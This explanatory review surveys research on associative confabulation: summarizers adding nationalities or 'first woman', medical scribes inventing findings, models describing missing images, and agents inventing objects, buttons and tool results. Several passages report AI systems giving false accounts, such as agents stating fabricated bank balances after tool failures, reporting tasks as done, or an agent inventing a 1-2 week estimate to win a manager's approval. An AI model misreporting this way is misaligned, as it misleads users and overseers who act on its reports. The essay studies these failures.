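Ladhak and colleagues attribute the low rates for PEGASUS to copying. A model that copies a phrase such as "a former athlete from France" also copies the correct nationality. A more abstractive model, which rewrites the source in its own words, has to choose how to describe the athlete, and the name can influence that choice.

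Copying is probably only part of the reason. PEGASUS also had weaker associations to begin with, matching only 44% of the Asian names to the right country. The adapter version of BART copied slightly less than the fully trained one but made about half as many errors. The measure treats a summary that mentions no nationality as correct, so a model can lower its error rate by leaving nationality out.

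Training fewer of BART's parameters reduced its overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% with adapters and to 4.6% with only the last layer. Training the whole model on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail or from the *New York Times* instead of XSum also reduced errors. However, BART still tended to insert the countries it could guess from a name, with a correlation of 0.91 for the CNN and Daily Mail version and 0.94 for the *New York Times* version.

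A likely explanation is that pre-training determines which country a name suggests, while training on summaries determines how readily the model adds something that isn't in the article. XSum encourages additions because its summaries are the articles' own introductory sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A model trained to imitate them learns to add background, which it fills in from its associations. This would also explain why BART made fewer errors when fewer of its parameters could adapt to XSum, even though it then kept more of what it had learned in pre-training.

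Training only the last layer removed 77% of the errors for European names but 57% of those for Asian names, so the remaining errors fell more heavily on people with Asian names than before.

### Invented people and "first women"

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, used a similar method to study gender. They took 683 older news articles and made 20 versions of each by changing first names, pronouns and titles. Seven models then summarized these versions: BART and PEGASUS, each trained on two news collections, and three sizes of Llama 2.

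The gender of people in the articles had almost no effect on whether the summaries mentioned them. But the models also invented people who were not in the articles, and between 81% and 94% of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men, depending on the model.

Most of these additions probably have little to do with gender stereotypes. The models often inserted public figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon, and most people in the news at that time were men. Sometimes a model restored the name that the researchers had replaced, or added a first name where the article had only a surname. BART and PEGASUS also named journalists from the outlets whose articles they were trained on. The BART model trained on BBC articles mentioned Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times. The summaries usually presented these journalists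 as the article's author, which was always false.

Another BART error was more clearly linked to gender. When an article reported that a woman had been appointed to a senior position, the model sometimes added that she was the first woman to hold it. For example, it described Melissa Levin as her company's first female executive but made no such addition when the same article used a man's name. The summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. This is an association between women and "first" in news about appointments, and swapping the names shows that gender triggered it. The error was rare, given that BART summarized more than 6,800 all-female versions. Steen and Markert found no similar pattern in the other six models.

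### Training a model to ignore small changes

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to prevent these errors by making models less sensitive to small changes in the input. Their method works on models with a separate encoder, which turns the article into numerical features e. During training, the method changes the features slightly:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the reference summary. The gradient ∂L/∂e shows which way to change each feature to increase the loss, and ε sets the size of the change. The model then has to produce the original reference summary from the altered features. If it learns to do this, changing a name should affect the rest of the summary less.

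BART's error rate on the name-swapping test fell from 5.6% to 1.8% overall and from 13.4% to 4.4% for Asian names. A simpler method, which added training articles translated into German and back, lowered the overall rate only to 4.0%. The starting rate of 5.6% is less than half what Ladhak and colleagues measured for BART, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the training and test setup.

The paper's claim that the improvement came without a loss of quality is generous, because ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from 43.5 to 40.0. The method also left the error rate for Asian names at about 2.5 times the overall rate.

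Flan-T5, a model trained to follow many kinds of instructions, had an error rate of only 0.76% without the method and 0.72% with it. Newer models may therefore make this mistake much less often, though Flan-T5 also differs from BART in other ways. Most current language models have no separate encoder, and Gupta and colleagues leave adapting the method to them for future work.

Another example in the paper suggests the method doesn't stop other associations. The source reported that a gunman at a Texas church had killed two people before a security volunteer shot him. A model trained with AdvSumm wrote that he had killed two people and wounded three others. News reports of shootings usually give the number of wounded next to the number of dead, so the added detail looks like an associative confabulation, although the paper doesn't test what caused it.

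### Additions that happen to be true

When an article mentions only "Mr. Gorbachev" and the summary calls him Mikhail Gorbachev, the added first name is true but absent from the source. The summary is therefore factual but not entirely faithful, though the difference hardly matters in this case.

An added detail matters more when the reader wants to know what the source contains. Suppose a doctor's note about a patient with diabetes lists no medication, and the summary adds metformin because doctors commonly prescribe it for diabetes. The patient may well be taking it, but a pharmacist who reads the summary will assume that the doctor recorded the drug, and won't think to ask why it is missing from the note. A lawyer who reads a summary of a witness statement about a robbery needs to know whether the witness mentioned a gun. If the summary adds one because robberies often involve guns, it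 misleads the lawyer about the statement, even if the robber had a gun.

Such additions also make a summary unreliable for confirming what the reader already expects. If the summary of a diabetic patient's record would mention metformin whether or not the record does, a pharmacist can't use it to check whether the record lists the drug.

Researchers disagree about whether such additions should count as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict rules wrongly penalize legitimate medical inference in clinical notes. The annotation rules in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) allow general medical knowledge and advice but treat other facts as errors if the source doesn't support them. This is a sensible compromise, since general advice isn't a claim about what happened to the patient.

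"Unsupported" can mean different things for a doctor and a model. In data that *Reverse Probing* (2026) uses, medical experts compared summaries written for patients with the hospital notes behind them. They marked 7.3% of the text as unsupported in 100 summaries by doctors, and 2.1% in 100 by language models. A doctor may know things about a patient that never reached the notes, so many of the doctors' additions are probably true. A model that has only the notes can add details about the patient only by inference or association, so its lower rate doesn't make each addition more trustworthy.

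### How often do recent models add unsupported content?

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 count unsupported content without testing where it came from. In late 2025, Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, had models summarize more than 7,700 articles. Its detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best result, and 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Vectara told the models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge, so true additions also broke the rules. This could partly explain why several of the stronger models did worse, but Vectara doesn't separate true additions from false ones.

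The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* gives rates from a different automatic judge, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), acknowledges that automatic methods still have difficulty identifying hallucinations, so small differences between models may mean little.

Two medical studies found unsupported claims in AI-written text but did not trace them to association either. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main failure for all three. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the other study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari and colleagues (2025),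 in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They marked 1.47% as hallucinated and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

Published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, partly because studies count different things. If 1.47% of sentences are false and a note has 25 sentences, about 31% of notes will contain at least one false sentence, assuming that the errors are independent:

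1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 0.31

A rate per sentence can therefore look reassuring while a rate per note, for the same system, looks alarming.

The totals also mix errors with different causes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three commercial AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. In one test consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The splint came from the conversation, so the error was a failure to follow the clinician's change of mind. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of other conversations by type, such as naming the wrong speaker or adding outside context, but not by cause.

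Some scribe errors do seem to come from learned associations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial at an outpatient clinic in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. The notes contained drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that are common in medical notes but that nobody had discussed. Staff also reported that the software leaned toward particular diagnoses "and their typical features". In an example from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a heart patient described a history of cancer, and the draft note then included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The same software turned the drug name nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun", which is more likely a mishearing. None of these reports describes a test that changed one detail of a consultation, as Ladhak and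 colleagues did with names.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23 to 25% in its summaries of stroke treatment reports. Many errors concerned the side of the body or the blood vessel that doctors had reopened. The paper suggests that models combine these terms wrongly because the terms are so common in radiology reports, but it doesn't test this explanation.

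The best recent evidence of learned associations affecting a widely used product comes from Apple Intelligence, which summarizes messages and notifications on Apple devices. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, the model assigned the pronoun to one person, and 67% of these assignments followed gender stereotypes. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* adds that the assignments closely matched the share of women in each profession in the United States.

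Some of these assignments would fit a stereotype by chance. Suppose that association determines a share x of them and that the rest split evenly. Then

x + (1 − x) ÷ 2 = 0.67

which gives x = 0.34, so association would account for about a third of the assignments.

AI Forensics also tested 900 ambiguous texts involving other social groups. One text left unclear which of two clients had tested positive for an unnamed condition, and the summary assigned the result to the gay client. Apple's model invented such a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links followed stereotypes. By the same calculation, association explains invented links in about 7% of all summaries. The figure is about 1% for Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a third as many parameters, so a small model can make this error less often than Apple's did.

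## What do models report when the image is missing?

Associative confabulation is most extreme when the image is missing. If a caption adds a sink to a photograph of a kitchen, most of the caption still describes the photograph. But if someone asks what is on the counter and the photograph failed to upload, every detail in the answer comes from the question and the model's learned associations with kitchens. The correct response is to point out that there is no photograph.

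Models often confidently describe an image that nobody gave them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such a description a mirage. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories. They sent the questions without images and didn't mention that anything was missing. GPT-5 then checked the responses, and a response counted as a mirage if it neither expressed uncertainty nor admitted that there was no image. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

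When asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon, and GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings. All three are common subjects of astronomical photographs, so association probably explains these answers. Gemini 3 Pro also reported the number BYR 3342 on a nonexistent Texas license plate and exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. Association can explain why the plate number had letters and digits, but the model probably guessed the particular ones.

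The 60% figure is less certain than the examples, because GPT-5 did not check whether a response described an image. A refusal that didn't mention the missing image would also count as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared a similar automatic judge with human labels and found that only 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages. However, their judge was a weaker model, and their test included wrong images as well as blank ones. The judge also flagged accurate descriptions of the wrong image, which cannot happen in Phantom-0.

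The rate also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a typical instruction from image tests, to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100% for most models. Consumer chat apps detected missing images more often than developer interfaces did, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage. Software that counts an attachment before the upload fails could have the same effect.

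### Why the invented scans show disease

Asadi and colleagues tested what models invent in medical cases by telling Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, then asking for a description and a final diagnosis. They said the image was a skin mole, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray or a pathology slide, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common results, but the model reported disease more often overall. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often.

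The prompt probably contributed to this, since it asked for a diagnosis and people who have a brain MRI usually have symptoms. Ahmed and colleagues suggest another reason, that images enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. An ECG in a textbook is more likely to show a heart attack than one from a routine check-up. If this explanation is right, the model has correctly learned what usually accompanies a published ECG, but that is a poor guide to the user's own ECG. Neither group examined the training data to confirm this.

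### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard image and video tests without the images or videos. They calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' mirage scores, meaning their accuracy without images divided by their accuracy with them, averaged 70 to 80%, but lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing among five options would get 20% right, and subtracting those 20 points from both accuracies lowers the score to 57%.

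Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA questions right without images and 68.8% with them, according to counts in the paper. The images therefore more than doubled its accuracy, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model, on every test, got more of its accuracy from the text than it gained from the images.

They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, the model beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

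A model that has never received an X-ray can't have learned to read one. It must have learned patterns in how the test's questions and answer options are written, which the radiologists presumably had no chance to study. We can therefore learn little about radiologists from the result, and a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model can interpret X-rays, even if it receives the images.

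As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. With three models, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in three tests. Many of those questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

so the method would discard about half of the questions even if nobody could answer them without the image.

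On the MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. This suggests that the language prior still influences the answer when the image is present. The cleaning had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image, so any answer it repeated with the image was wrong. The remaining questions may also be harder, but difficulty alone would more likely lower the score to about 20%.

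### Why "take your best guess" lowers accuracy

In another comparison, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse with this instruction in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two, a split very unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop is surprising, because telling a model that the image is missing removes no information about the answer. Asadi and colleagues conclude that models have two modes. A model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the test when it proceeds as if there were an image.

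There may be a simpler explanation. The added instruction also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, and it made the prompt less like test questions the model may have seen in training. Small cues like these can affect accuracy. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate without images when the prompt named the test. A better comparison would tell the model that the image is missing but ask it to answer as if the image were there.

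To find questions that don't require the image, test designers often ask a model to guess the answers without it. Under either explanation, the result means that this method will miss some of those questions.

### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI runs a similar check on its own models by removing the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 failed this check 87% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on some tasks with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

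The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives failure rates of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for GPT-5.2. For prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2's rate was 89%. OpenAI explains that the model prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. This is plausible, as an integer leaves no room to mention a missing chart, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules. OpenAI lists these failures under deception, although an attempted answer doesn't show that the model internally represented the chart as missing.

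Recent Claude models seem to do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It reports that Mythos Preview invented content in 6.2% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the best earlier Claude model. The prompts weren't limited to images, so the rate for missing images could be different.

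Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with 1,000 questions, replacing the correct image with a black one, a wrong one of the same kind or an unrelated one. The models answered as if they had the correct image in 45 to 88% of cases. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell with size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. These rates are probably too high, because the main judge in this study also flagged more mirages than people did. Training the models further to decline such questions reduced the rates sharply, but it also made the models decline some valid questions.

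As with invented objects, comparable rates don't seem to be available for the strongest public models of late 2026. Given the reversal between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it isn't safe to assume that the newer models no longer have the problem.

### Can a model ignore an image it has?

A mirage is easy to identify when there is no image, but not when a model receives an image and ignores it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

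The researchers ran each question with and without its image, then labeled the answer the model gave with the image. They labeled it "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead pointed out that the image was missing. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and for their main comparison they kept the questions for which different wordings led to different labels. A probe trained on these pairs can't succeed just by recognizing the topic.

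On radiology questions, probes that used the activations from the run with the image predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A simple classifier that used only the words of the response was right 62% and 59% of the time. So the activations seem to contain some information that the words don't, but too little to identify individual mirages reliably.

Another kind of probe reached 97% and 96% by using the difference between the activations with and without the image, but it may only be detecting that the model's two responses differ. The labels depend on how similar those responses are, and the researchers recorded the activations while the model processed them. A response about a missing image will produce very different activations from a description of a scan.

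Hao and Floresca (2026) argue in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* that the labels themselves are also doubtful, because a model can analyze a scan and reach the conclusion it would have guessed without it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form a false image internally and answer from that. To separate the two, they measure how much the question helps the model find the correct answer when there is no image:

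index = log P(correct answer, given the question) − log P(correct answer, given only "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions, so the radiology questions made the correct answer slightly less likely. Ovis still gave mirage-like answers to them, so the researchers hypothesize that it may have relied on a false internal image. The index can't establish this, because a question that doesn't favor the correct answer may still favor a wrong one, which the model could then produce from the text alone.

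### Is a mirage a kind of hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages differ in kind from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to its account of a real image. A model producing a mirage treats a nonexistent image as its evidence, so even a correct answer can be a mirage. The distinction matters because a reader has no image to check a mirage against.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a mirage as the model's ordinary behavior with the image left out. They suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

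P(answer, given the question and no image) = sum over possible images of P(answer, given the question and that image) × P(that image, given the question)

On this account, models fill in the invented sink and the invented scan in the same way, but from different amounts of evidence. The formula is an assumption about what models do, but it fits the medical test, in which 200 identical requests produced a range of diagnoses.

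They also suggest why training doesn't prevent mirages. The less an image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer, the less the standard training loss penalizes a model for ignoring it, and images often add little. Training also normally pairs each question with the right image, so the model never learns what to do without one. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 more questions with the right images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. The model may simply have learned to answer more directly, since instructing it to do so raised the rate to 90% without any further training.

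If the difference is one of degree, there should be intermediate cases between a clear image and none. Hao and Floresca looked for them by adding noise or blur to medical images in 14 steps, ending with a black image. They used only cases that the model MedGemma had at first answered correctly and confidently, and they let it abstain. They then found the step at which it was confidently correct no more often than if it had always given the most common answer. At that step, it still chose an answer instead of abstaining in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some cases went from a correct answer to a wrong one and later to abstention, while others switched back and forth, so there was no clear line between answering from the image and answering without it.

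The two views are compatible if a mirage involves two failures. The model fails to act on the absence of an image, then fills in much of the description from learned associations, as it does when it adds a sink to a kitchen. Only the first failure is new, and it seems to vary separately from the associations. OpenAI's training and a change in output format both greatly altered how often models answered, but probably neither changed what the models expect a chart to show.

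## What do agents and video monitors report that was not there?

An AI agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, writes down its interpretation, chooses an action and receives the next observation. An observation may be a camera frame, a screenshot, a file or the output of a tool, which is any outside program the agent can call, such as a database search. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named work on missing images, divides a typical agent's input into the task instructions, the history of earlier steps and the current observation. The history includes the agent's own statements. If the agent wrongly writes that a kitchen in a photograph has a sink, every later step can receive that sentence as input, whether or not the photograph is still available to check it against.

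A video monitor has a simpler job, which is to watch footage and report anything unusual. Its errors are closest to those in captions.

### Judging an event by its surroundings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, looked for learned associations behind such errors. They analyzed how often visible things appear in pretraining data alongside phrases that suggest normal or abnormal events, then tested models under different data settings. The models tended to follow these pairings and made mistakes when a familiar object appeared in a scene that didn't match its usual meaning. To give an invented example, a model whose training data shows baseball bats mainly in games might report nothing unusual when a man carries one into a bank.

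The researchers then trained models on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning, so that the models could no longer infer the answer from the familiar object alone. Detection improved on six benchmarks, particularly where the right answer depends on the scene. This supports the association explanation, though extra practice at spotting anomalies could account for some of the improvement.

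Monitors can also miss events that did happen. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a "strong normality bias" in surveillance video, where models often fail to recognize crimes or describe them too mildly. It attributes this partly to training data, in which safe and ordinary scenes are much more common than crimes. For a security guard this may be the worse error, because an alarm prompts someone to check the footage and a report that nothing happened doesn't. But a model might also describe a crime mildly because its training discouraged it from accusing people, not because it learned that crimes are rare.

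Other studies suggest further causes. *VideoHallu* (2025) uses synthetic videos that defy common sense, and its results suggest that models answer from knowledge of what normally happens. *VERHallu* (2026) finds that most video models rely on static information, such as the first frame, and largely ignore how events develop. If a video opens on an ordinary-looking shop and then shows a robbery, such a model may report an ordinary day. *ELV-Halluc* describes models that interpret individual frames correctly but combine them into the wrong event.

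Moving the robbery to the first frame could separate these causes. A model that neglects later frames should then report the robbery, but one that associates shops with ordinary shopping might still miss it.

### Sending a robot to a missing dishwasher

A robot that acts on a false description can do more damage. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, give the example of a robot told to put knives in a dishwasher when the room has none. In the kind of system they study, the error would develop like this:

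1. A perception program turns the camera image into a list of objects and their possible states. The list includes knives and a cabinet but no dishwasher.
2. A language model reads the list and the instruction, then writes a formal goal: the knives should be inside the dishwasher. The invented object enters the system here.
3. A planning program turns the goal into actions, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it.
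4. The robot performs the actions on whatever it finds. The researchers suggest that it might put the knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall.
5. If the robot then reports from its plan, it tells its owner that the knives are in the dishwasher.

The experiment tests the second step, and I added the fifth to extend the example. The model receives the scene as a list of words, so it can't have mistaken a cabinet for a dishwasher. This rules out visual error, the main alternative explanation for invented objects in captions.

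The researchers gave 12 models 2,574 prompts in which the instruction didn't match the list of objects. The prompts came from two household simulators. In one condition, the researchers added an absent object that was irrelevant to the task to the instruction, such as a printer that the robot should avoid while shelving books. In others, they removed objects that the task needed. The table shows how many absent objects appeared in the goals for VirtualHome, the harder simulator.

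| Model | Irrelevant object added to the instruction | Some needed objects removed | All needed objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

These high rates come from a deliberately difficult test of older models. With the original prompts, GPT-4o invented only 1% of the objects in its goals.

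The instruction often names the missing object, so a model could write "dishwasher" by copying the instruction. Copying probably explains much of Gemma-2-9B's error, since that model also included most of the irrelevant objects. It doesn't explain the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ignored nearly all the irrelevant objects but used about half of the missing objects that the task needed.

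This leaves two explanations, association and pressure to complete the task. The experiment can't fully separate them, because the objects a task needs are usually also the ones mentioned with it in text. Models invented a missing washing machine but not the missing soap, which Chakraborty and colleagues interpret as "a strong co-occurrence bias". But the washing machine is also more important to the task, so the same result could come from pressure to produce a workable plan. A better test would use two missing objects that serve the purpose equally well, one usual and one unusual, such as a sponge and a sock for wiping a table.

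Results from the second simulator, BEHAVIOR, offer some indirect evidence that association contributes to these errors. BEHAVIOR's instructions are more literal, such as placing a modem under a table, while VirtualHome has tasks like writing an email, where the model must infer that it needs a computer. If the model were copying objects from the instructions, it should make more errors when they are literal, but GPT-4o used only 10.7% of the removed objects in BEHAVIOR. However, BEHAVIOR's tasks are also simpler, which could lower the rate too.

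The evidence of pressure to produce a plan is stronger. When the researchers told three small models which objects the models had invented, the revised goals still included 25 to 42% of the missing objects in the condition where everything necessary was absent. In another case, a model told to pick up a cat wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but still set a goal of picking up some trousers instead.

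### Buttons that are not on the screen

Agents that operate screens can make the same mistake with buttons. Zhang, Sun and colleagues saved the complete input agents received at moments when they were likely to go wrong, then asked a range of models for the next action. When the task was impossible, for example because the page lacked a necessary field, GPT-4o acted on invented or misread information 59% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41%. A model judged the actions, and its judgments matched people's only 76% of the time, so small differences between these rates mean little. The rates don't apply to ordinary use because the moments were selected for likely errors.

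Missing context can't explain most of these errors, because the researchers kept only moments at which the agent's input contained enough evidence for the right decision. Without that restriction, an agent might invent a button because a long history no longer fits in its input and the relevant page has dropped out.

The researchers suspect that training for conversation causes the invented details, since it encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses. Training that rewarded agents for claiming success could have the same effect. The study compares finished models and doesn't vary their training, so it can't show whether the cause is either kind of training or a learned link between, say, forms and "Submit" buttons.

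Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, asked models to locate screen elements, including many that were absent, such as a bus ticket icon. On English screens, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Gemini 2.0 gave coordinates for 28 to 33% of the absent elements. The rate was 59% for UI-TARS-7B and 75% for SeeClick, two models built specifically for operating screens.

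The prompt probably raised these rates, because it told models to output only coordinates, which left them no way to report that the element was missing. The instruction to output only an integer similarly made GPT-5.2 answer questions about missing charts. The specialized models may also have learned almost entirely from examples in which the requested element existed.

The study instead emphasizes weak parsing, or models' failure to identify what is on the screen. Models that parse well tend to make fewer errors, but there are clear exceptions. GPT-4o had a lower average parsing score than GUI-Actor-7B (20.2 versus 51.8) but rejected more of the absent elements (69% versus 63%). Researchers could test the role of association by comparing how often models reject absent elements that users would expect on a given screen and ones they wouldn't, as POPE does for photographs with its adversarial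 and random sets.

Some false reports about screens come from text that the agent reads along with the image. Many agents receive both a screenshot of a web page and the page's underlying text description of its elements. The two can disagree, for instance when a clock or a share price changes between captures. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by editing only the text. In one, the screenshot showed a control labeled "Reservations" while the text called it "Budget Truck".

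In cases where the model had read the screenshot correctly on its own, GPT-5.4 followed the wrong text 51% of the time, GPT-4o 69%, and four open models 30 to 75%. On unedited web pages whose text had gone out of date, models followed the old text in up to 88% of cases.

A user would see an agent report something that isn't on the screen, but the false words were in the agent's input, so learned association isn't needed to explain the error. When the researchers removed only the conflicting value from the text, the models usually went back to reporting what the screenshot showed. Trusting the text is generally reasonable, because it normally matches the screen. The researchers counted the screenshot as correct because that is what a person would see.

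### Results that no tool returned

Agents also report numbers that their tools never supplied. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as a bank balance or a patient's hemoglobin level, and made it call a tool that was set up to return nothing usable. The model answered dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. In nearly all of these it gave an unsupported value, and in the rest it gave a false excuse for not providing one. When the tool reported an error, the model never answered dishonestly.

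The rates for the different kinds of failure suggest that most of these answers were not invented from nothing:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
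| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |

The study also counts an answer as fabricated if it repeats unusable content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" The first three rows account for about 77% of the dishonest answers, and in those conditions the model usually had something to repeat. An empty result is a better test of invention, but the study also counts an answer as fabricated if the model reads missing data as zero.

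All the people and accounts were fictional, so the model couldn't recall their true values. Learned associations could still supply a typical value, such as a normal hemoglobin level. If they did, the invented values should cluster around what is typical for the patient's age and sex, and changing either detail should change the values. The study doesn't include this analysis.

A small change to the prompt reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The new prompt required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and it listed what counts as failure. This can't have changed what the model associates with bank balances, so much of the problem seems to be that the original prompt required an answer and included no instructions for when there wasn't one.

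In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied longer tasks with real files and databases. They ran four agents 2,100 times with a fault planned for one of the tools, and counted how often the final answer stated something wrong as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

To find out what caused the errors, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. The study calls this fabrication, but the agent had added up real numbers and wrongly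 assumed that the data were complete.

Telling agents never to invent a value reduced wrong answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. Learned association is a more plausible explanation for the wrong answers after an explicit denial, but the study doesn't trace where those values came from.

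Reasoning seems to help in some situations and harm in others. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers rose to 25.6%. But *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tests whether models invent a tool they don't have along with its output, concludes that stronger reasoning makes this more common. Both findings can hold because reasoning can help an agent notice bad data and also help it devise a way to finish an impossible task.

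### How one false statement spreads

False observations matter more in agents than in captions because people and later steps act on them. In a simulated software company, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to ask the chief technology officer, Sarah Johnson, to approve taking some code repositories offline for a security inspection. She asked how long it would take. The agent had no information about this but replied "about 1-2 weeks" and added that ongoing work would be affected. A real manager might have planned around that estimate and passed it on to colleagues as a fact from the security team.

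One to two weeks is a common length for such work, so association is a plausible source of the estimate. Or the agent may have needed an answer to get approval and picked any reasonable number. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang, Sun and colleagues could ask the same question in tasks that usually take different lengths of time. If the estimate changed to suit each task, association would explain the number, though not why the agent gave one.

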